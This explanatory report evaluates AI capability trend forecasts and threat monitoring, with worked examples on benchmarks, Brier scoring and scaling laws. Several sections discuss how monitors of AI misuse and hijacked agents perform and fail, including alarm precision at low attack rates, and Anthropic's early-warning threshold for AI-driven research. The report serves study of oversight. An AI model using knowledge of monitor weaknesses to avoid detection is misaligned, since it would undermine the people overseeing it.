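# Forecasting AI capabilities from trends and monitoring emerging AI threats: how reliable each method is

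## What trend forecasts and threat monitoring are, and how to judge them

Trend forecasts and threat monitoring are the two main ways to use measurements to anticipate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will soon be able to do and what harm may follow. A trend forecast is a prediction made by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to a future date. Threat monitoring means repeatedly checking for chosen signs of a specific threat, with a rule for when to raise an alarm. Expert surveys and prediction markets are also used to make forecasts, but they collect opinions rather than measurements.

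Two research organisations, Epoch AI and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), publish much of the trend data. Monitoring is spread across more groups. Developers test their own models and search records of how customers use them, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models, and various outsiders count harms after they occur.

Trend forecasts estimate what future AI models will be able to do, while threat monitoring finds out how people are misusing AI now. A forecaster can correctly predict that models will soon find most flaws in ordinary software without knowing who will exploit that ability. A team that catches a criminal group using AI this month learns a lot about the group but very little about next year's models.

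### From measurements to a forecast

A forecaster starts with an indicator, a quantity that people have measured the same way for several years. It could be the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), the amount of computation used to train a model, or the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

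Raw indicators rarely rise in a straight line, so forecasters transform them. For a quantity with no upper limit, they usually take the logarithm, which turns steady doubling into a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. A straight line through test scores would soon pass 100%, so for percentages they use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks the model solves. On that scale, the rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are equal steps. A steady rise in log-odds therefore appears in the raw scores as an S-curve that flattens near the top.

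The last step is to fit the line, extend it and state an interval. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) is a very simple example. It fits a least-squares line to the logarithm of the 80% time horizon for ten GPT models and extends it to the end of 2030, five years past the last measurement. METR's dataset held 32 models at the time, so selecting which ones to include was also a judgment.

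Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) were more careful in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores, fitting each method to older models and measuring its error on newer ones. Predicting a score directly from a model's release date gave a root mean square error of 12.5 percentage points for the best models of each period. Predicting a general rating first and then converting it into a score worked better. The error fell to 9.5 points with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two models' answers, and to 8.2 with a composite of other benchmark results. They still used Elo for their actual forecasts because almost every leading model had an Elo rating and many lacked the benchmark results.

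To calculate the interval, Pimpale and colleagues resampled their data points at random 10,000 times, refitted the curves each time and reported the spread of the results. This technique, called bootstrapping, accounts for chance in which models were sampled, but not for error from choosing the wrong curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to the growth that METR describes with an exponential, and predicts a plateau "in the near future", while METR's curve keeps steepening. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported rapid improvement in November 2026, and no such plateau had appeared by then. Still, an interval around either curve would have left out the other possibility.

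Some forecasters use judgement to widen the interval. In January 2026, the trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that she raised this to 24 hours because recent growth looked faster, and put her 20th percentile at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40. By early March, METR had estimated one model's time horizon at roughly 12 hours, up from about five when she made the forecast, and she called her software forecasts much too conservative.

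### What the forecaster takes for granted

Forecasting a trend beyond the last data point assumes that the measuring instrument and the causes of growth will stay the same, and that the indicator will stay linked to the harm.

The instrument includes both the test questions and the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and retry. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, with a deliberately simple scaffold. The same model scored 62.2% with the best public scaffold. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for simple scaffolds and 87% for the best ones, and anybody checking them has to know which one applies.

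Benchmarks also become less useful once the best models solve nearly every task, because the scores no longer distinguish between those models (saturation). Somebody then has to build a harder benchmark. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of fifty new tasks of 32 hours each. Two people must do every task to establish how long it takes, which comes to 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily more than a million dollars. Forecasters then have to estimate how results on the new benchmark relate to the old series.

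Even a benchmark that is still usable may have an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's time horizon estimates from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolates from growth in the 2-to-30-minute range will overestimate later growth, even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

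Extrapolating a trend can also mislead when the causes of growth change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends a combined capability score to 2028 but acknowledges that its method does not account for what drives the trend. Progress might slow if training computation grows more slowly, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the research on their successors. A lasting change of pace like these is called a trend break. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* attributes much of the progress since 2024 to one such break, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction.

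The remaining assumption, the link to harm, is probably the one people check least. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify and developers can train on them directly. It warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. His data are also limited because staff choose which jobs to give AI, so the records reflect what people ask of it as well as what it can do.

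The link can also fail in the opposite direction. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that for some tasks any success rate above zero matters. This matters greatly for harm, because an attacker who can try a thousand times may succeed even when the average success rate is very low. The essay adds that a small increase in score may reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse, and concludes that scores can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are.

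### The parts of a monitoring system

Monitoring needs a sign worth watching, a sensor that detects it, a threshold at which someone must be told, and a response agreed in advance. *Early warning system*, a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), gives a similar list for disasters: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, official communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. All four are required, so a seismograph with no evacuation plan would not be an early warning system.

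In AI, the later steps in getting from monitoring to action are less developed than the earlier ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that current thresholds describe intolerable outcomes but lack robust methods for measuring them, and it calls for rules that specify which risk estimate triggers which action. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes pairing a trigger level for each risk indicator with a measurable target for each safeguard, set to keep the risk tolerable as capabilities grow.

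A monitor can look in four places, and they differ mostly in how early a sign appears and how far one can trust it.

Developers can test new models before release. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind promises "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The threshold is set below the dangerous level to leave a safety margin. But the results still depend on the scaffold, and testers who get a score of 33% from a model that could reach 62% with a better scaffold can wrongly record a danger as absent.

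Usage records show what real users, including attackers, do with a model, but there are far too many for people to read. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier protocol in which human reviewers could examine only 2% of sessions. It observes that review capacity, rather than any target for accuracy, determines the alarm level in practice.

Evidence from outside AI developers includes police reports, security firms' findings and incident databases (public collections of reported harms). Most of this evidence arrives after the harm has happened. But it can cover models that people run on their own machines, where no developer keeps a log.

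New capabilities exist first inside AI laboratories, where outsiders see least. One recent case shows all the parts of a monitoring system. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one (the sign and the alarm level). By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development (the response). METR was part of the sensor and spent eleven weeks working with internal test scores and staff interviews.

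Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can hardly settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

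### Scoring a forecast

Calibration measures whether, over many forecasts, events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. About a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should happen, and about four in five 80% intervals should contain the true value. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. With only ten forecasts at 20%, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a one in nine chance that none comes true. Trend forecasts make the problem worse because they share a curve, so one break in the trend can produce ten misses at once. Sarma and colleagues also caution that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-range, well-specified questions may do badly on long-range, vague ones.

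The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, grades each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it occurs and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every forecast.

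Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The remaining term, q(1 − q), depends only on the question. Good scores are easier to get on questions whose outcomes are nearly certain, so forecasters' scores are comparable only when they answer the same questions.

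Cotra's forecast is a current example of the 20% case. Her 80th percentile of 40 hours means she gave a 20% chance that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 will exceed 40 hours. If it does, she scores 0.64 on that question. It may be hard to tell, because METR's 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both her 15-hour and 40-hour figures. A saturated benchmark makes it harder to score old forecasts as well as to make new ones.

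### Scoring an alarm

The two basic measures of monitoring are the detection rate, the share of real cases that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that do. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests language models that watch for misbehaviour by AI, and scores them on their false alarm rate and their miss rate, the share of real cases they miss.

Neither number tells the people on duty how many of their alarms are real. That share, the precision, also depends on how rare the real cases are. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is a real case of misuse, and that a monitor catches 95% of real cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. A million sessions then look like this:

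| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the general formula for this share, called precision. The share of real cases times the detection rate gives the rate of true alarms, and the share of harmless cases times the false alarm rate gives the rate of false alarms. Precision is the rate of true alarms divided by the sum of the two rates. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless sessions.

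A detector can look strong on the standard measure and still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. Given one attack and one harmless run at random, one of these detectors ranks the attack as more suspicious 88% of the time. Yet when attacks make up 2% of runs, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When they make up 0.1%, a calculated 0.4% of its alerts are true. The share also depends on how hard the harmless runs are to classify. With attacks at 2%, 11.7% of alerts were true when every harmless run was plainly harmless, and 3.9% when every one was a hard case. Benchmarks contain a far higher share of misuse than any deployed system encounters, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a monitor will work in deployment.

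A monitor with low precision can still be useful, depending on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm triggers a second automated check with the same error rates, and the two monitors make independent mistakes, nearly half of the alarms that pass both checks are real. Two similar models are unlikely to make independent mistakes, however. If each alarm instead leads to cutting off a paying customer or waking an engineer, operators will not tolerate a hundred false alarms per real one for long. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists the harms of false alarms, including alarm fatigue, in which tired staff ignore true alarms too.

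The detection rate can't be calculated exactly, because its denominator is all real cases, including those that everybody missed, and missed cases come to light only if something else exposes them. For tests of new models, there are also too few cases to estimate a rate, since there are only a few dozen leading models and few of those are dangerous. Evidence about monitoring for threats like these has to come from individual cases.

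### Whether there was time to act

An accurate warning is useless if it comes too late to act on. Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. Response time is the time needed to put a protective measure in place once somebody has accepted the warning. For both forecasts and alarms, lead time must exceed response time. UNDRR includes this requirement in its definition of a warning system, whose purpose is to let people take "timely action" before the hazard arrives.

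Whether a warning comes early enough depends on the response it calls for. Five months is enough time to ban an account, but not to set up the retraining programmes and unemployment insurance that Sarma and colleagues discuss, which take years of legislative and administrative work. It also depends on which event the warning is about. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists inside a company, when it is widely deployed, and when it affects society. A warning may come too late for the first but in good time for the last.

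Any delay in accepting a warning also reduces lead time. METR published its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date of those models. If METR is right, a protective measure that had to wait for that judgement would have started sixteen weeks late.

Four questions, then, decide how the two methods did in any given case:

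1. What was forecast? Only a number with a date, on a named indicator, published before the outcome, can earn a score.
2. What happened? The answer has to come from the same indicator, or from one that somebody has tied to it.
3. What did monitoring see, and when? The first sign, the alarm and the public disclosure often have three different dates, and the lead time changes with the choice.
4. Was there time to act? That requires naming the measure, how long it takes, and who had to accept the warning before work on it could begin.

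## Forecasts of test scores, 2021 to 2026

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest AI forecasts to check, because the forecaster names a test and a date and someone later publishes the score. Several groups have made such forecasts since 2021. Most were too low, a few by a very wide margin. The handful that were too high help explain why most were too low.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains competition problems for high-school students, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what happens in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify images that someone has altered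 to fool it. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $80 per forecaster.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecast for video was about right, and the forecast for altered images was a little too high.

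Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, without the limit that Hypermind's software put on how wide an interval forecasters could enter. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Low pay and the software's limit may therefore not fully explain the Hypermind forecasters' errors.

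The size of the miss on MATH was partly due to luck. Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3%, and its developers released it on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier. The forecasters' mistake was to give almost no probability to a jump.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, based on the trend and a list of specific improvements he thought likely. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that they did well: MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU badly. The results again depended on the rules, which barred calculators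 and certain training data. One method that broke the data rule would have added about 10 points to the MATH score, and allowing it would probably have made his MATH forecast slightly too low instead of slightly too high.

### The tournament and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters (people with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

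Superforecasters and experts were asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems performed at gold level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. Those probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. On MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts), superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The experts did better, with 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

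The olympiad question is weaker evidence than it looks. A question about when an event will happen can settle early only if the event happens early, so the first questions to settle will include a disproportionate share of events that came sooner than people expected. The benchmark questions don't have this problem because they were about scores in a fixed year.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did no better than the trend either. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities outside AI, where extending the trend is hard to beat, so this result doesn't show that the method works well for AI.

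The institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the panel mostly forecasts far less progress than the heads of AI companies do. The experts also disagree widely with each other, which accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts.

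In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score may overstate progress, because the problem set changes over time and later sets may prove harder. The set also had only 15 problems, as a reader of the post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, about three more than the median forecast for 2026 implied. If one treats the 15 as a random draw from all such problems, the 95% interval around its score runs from roughly 15% to 58%. The 2026 forecast was still too low, since the rules count the best score on any set.

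### Six ways to extend a trend

Pimpale and colleagues wrote their forecasting methods as equations, so anyone can check which step failed. Forecasters on a panel don't have to explain how they get from past scores to a forecast.

Each method starts from one of two inputs, a model's release date or the logarithm of the computation used to train it. It then takes one of three routes to a benchmark score. The direct route fits an S-curve to the scores of the record-setting models. The other two go through a general rating, either Elo or a weighted composite of benchmark results called PC-1. They first fit a straight line to the ratings of the record-setting models, and then an S-curve from rating to score:

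rating = c × input + d

score = σ(e × rating + f), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In the first two formulas, c, d, e and f are fitted constants, while the e raised to a power in the last formula is Euler's number. Combining each of the two inputs with each of the three routes gives six methods.

For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method on the oldest group and tested it on the next, then fitted it on the two oldest and tested it on the third, and so on. The typical errors for record-setting models, in percentage points, were:

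| Route | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date predicts scores better than computation does, and Pimpale and colleagues suggest this is because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. They also caution that some of their test periods lasted only two months, so the table gives little evidence about errors over the roughly ten months that their real forecasts covered.

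Those forecasts were for January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the scores at the end of 2025 and the results of an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the same benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 66% with the best scaffolds, and the survey's median was 62%. The best score was 82%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research and where 1 is the level of a human expert, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 0.73, and the survey's median was 1.1. The result was 1.13, but it covers only five of the seven tasks.

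Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026. If their forecast rose evenly in log-odds from 66% in January, it would have passed 82% in about July 2026, at least six months after models reached that score. A defender who timed new protections by that forecast would have been half a year late. Running Cybench on each new model would have shown its score as soon as it came out.

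### SWE-bench Verified and its audits

SWE-bench Verified seems to be an exception. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, below both the paper's forecast of 87% for the best scaffolds (85% in one passage) and the survey's median of 88%. The paper's forecast of 54% or 55% for simple scaffolds is hard to check because the published records come from much better scaffolds.

The benchmark consists of 500 real software problems, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. Epoch AI cited estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors, and doubted that errors kept scores near 80%. But OpenAI's audit of February 2026 makes that explanation much more plausible. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem properly,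 with no inside knowledge of the tests, would therefore probably score at most about 84%, which is lower than both forecasts.

The same audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. This may be why models had together solved 87% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI, which is more than the ceiling would allow. One fault lowers the scores and the other raises them by an unknown amount, so a gap of six or seven points is poor evidence that anybody overestimated what models could do.

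### Joining benchmarks on one scale

A capability index avoids relying on any single benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* builds one by giving each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score of m on b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise from there. If a model's capability is 0.55 units above the difficulty, it scores 75% with a slope of 2 and 90% with a slope of 4.

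The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so the researchers set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

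The record score on the index has risen by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend gives a record of about 4.4 by October 2028, roughly three more steps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The researchers equate that score with tasks that take people 17 weeks. In their one backtest, a line fitted to the data up to September 2024 was slightly too low over the following year. They chose that date as a hard case because reasoning models, which set every later record in their data, were about to arrive. The index had already been growing roughly twice as fast since April 2024.

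A single number per model also hides differences between models. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than that number implies, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The newest benchmarks may be a bigger problem for forecasting. Nearly all models score close to zero on them, so the data come from the flat bottom of the S-curve, and the researchers think the method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. Forecasts of scores on them would then be too low.

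### A worked example: FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026. Suppose a forecaster in May wanted to predict the score for September.

A straight line through the two scores rises 43 points in ten months, or 4.3 points a month. Extending the line four more months gives 65%.

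In log-odds, a score of 5% is −2.94 and a score of 48% is −0.08, a rise of 2.86 in ten months, or 0.286 a month. At that rate, the log-odds would reach 1.07 after four more months, which is a score of 74%. This calculation uses the same S-curve as the capability index, but for one benchmark.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. On the log-odds line, that score was not due until June 2027.

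But the test had changed in between. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of all its problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4, down from 50. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the earlier scores may have been too low. In the extreme case where errors had made 42% of the old Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the 48% in May would have been 83% of the sound problems, and the 5% would have been 9%. The log-odds forecast from those figures is 96%, very close to the result, while the straight line gives an impossible 112%. If the errors had spoiled only 20% of the problems, the log-odds forecast would be 84%. Some of the forecast error probably came from the test rather than the curve, but it is hard to say how much without scores for the same models on both versions.

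Forecasters can also estimate how far scores might rise by counting the problems that any model has ever solved, on any run. When the best single run on FrontierMath scored 29%, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, between those two figures. But a new model can exceed the count, as happened on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), where the four best models had together solved three of the 15 problems before GPT-5.2 solved five on its own.

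### Whether the errors run one way

The table collects the forecasts of percentage scores. A plus sign means that the result was higher than the forecast.

| Benchmark and date | Source of forecast | Forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | Hypermind | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
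| Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | Hypermind | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40 | 40.7 | +0.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60 | 72.6 | +12.6 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62 | 82 | +20 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88 | 80.9 | −7.1 |
| Cybench, January 2026 | Pimpale and colleagues | 66 | 82 | +16 |
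| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | Pimpale and colleagues | 87 | 80.9 | −6.1 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Expert panel | 14 | at least 33 | at least +19 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, September 2026 | Log-odds line | 74 | 97.6 | +23.6 |

Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, and two of the three that were too high were for a benchmark with faulty tests. The forecasts are not independent, since some cover the same benchmark and many were affected by the same breakthroughs. Even so, they clearly tended to be too low, and all the large errors were in that direction.

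Earlier evidence was less clear. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive signs of a bias towards faster progress. Outside benchmarks, some forecasts were also clearly too high. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. However, they underestimated the combined revenue of three AI companies by nearly half.

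Forecasters' caution is one possible explanation, and it accounts for some of the misses. Several respondents to the AI Digest survey kept their Cybench forecasts low because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. In an earlier round of the expert panel, 23% of experts predicted that FrontierMath would be saturated by the end of 2030, but Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026. However, the fitted curves for Cybench and Tier 4 were also too low, which caution can't explain. The participants in the 2022 tournament also weren't cautious about technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

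AI models that act as forecasters offer another check on this explanation. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models to date scientific advances that came after their training data ended. All six dated them too late on average, by about 5 to 36 months depending on the model. The models seem to make the same error as human forecasters. However, every advance in the test had happened. Forecasters who are unsure when something will happen will tend to look late on such a list, because it leaves out events that people expected but that never came. The models may also have picked up caution from the human writing in their training data.

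The choice of curve explains only part of the error. On Tier 4, switching from a straight line to log-odds raised the forecast by nine points, but it was still 24 points too low. In 2021, few models tested on MATH had scored well above zero, and accuracy was rising only slowly with model size, so no curve through those points would have reached 50% within a year.

The difficulty of the benchmarks matters more. People build benchmarks that current models fail, and forecasters ask about them for the same reason. A forecast that starts from 7% has far more room to be too low than too high. The table fits this fairly well. The largest miss started from 6.9%, and SWE-bench Verified, where the forecasts were too high, already stood at 55% to 72% when the survey was open. The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, although the record was 2% when the survey opened. This looks like an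 exception, but OpenAI's o3 then raised the record to 24%, and the organisers updated the reference scores while people could still answer, so some forecasters had already seen the jump.

New methods also contributed to several of the misses. Minerva arrived between the forecast and the result on MATH, as did reasoning models in the backtest of the capability index. Pimpale and colleagues warned in early 2025 that reasoning models might make their forecasts too conservative, and their forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low. A new method can only raise a record score, so surprises of this kind always push results up relative to forecasts. A forecast can still be far too high if progress stalls, but progress didn't stall for long during any of these forecast periods, so the results since 2021 don't show how large that error would be.

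## Scaling laws and abilities that appear suddenly

Before a language model finishes training, developers can forecast very accurately how well it will predict text. They are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do.

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that the loss falls as a power law in model size, amount of training data and amount of computation. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws.

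A well-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which uses the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss, C is the training computation, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. The exponent b is negative and usually small. If it were −0.05, ten times the computation would cut the removable part of the loss by only 11%. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began. The prediction was very close. Outsiders can't repeat the check, because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its training computation.

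OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power law in computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The method only works for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because it can't extrapolate from a pass rate of zero.

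Even a clear trend can reverse. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. GPT-4 reversed that trend, and OpenAI cited this as an example of how some capabilities remain hard to predict.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³, so even a forecaster who had seen the GPT-3 results could have underestimated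 the computation LaMDA needed by a factor of about five.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates many of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer needs L correct tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly pᴸ. The same arithmetic applies to steps in a longer task. For an answer with 20 steps:

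| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At 70% accuracy per step, about one answer in 1,250 is fully correct, so a model that gets most steps right would still score zero on a 100-question test 92% of the time and appear to lack the ability completely.

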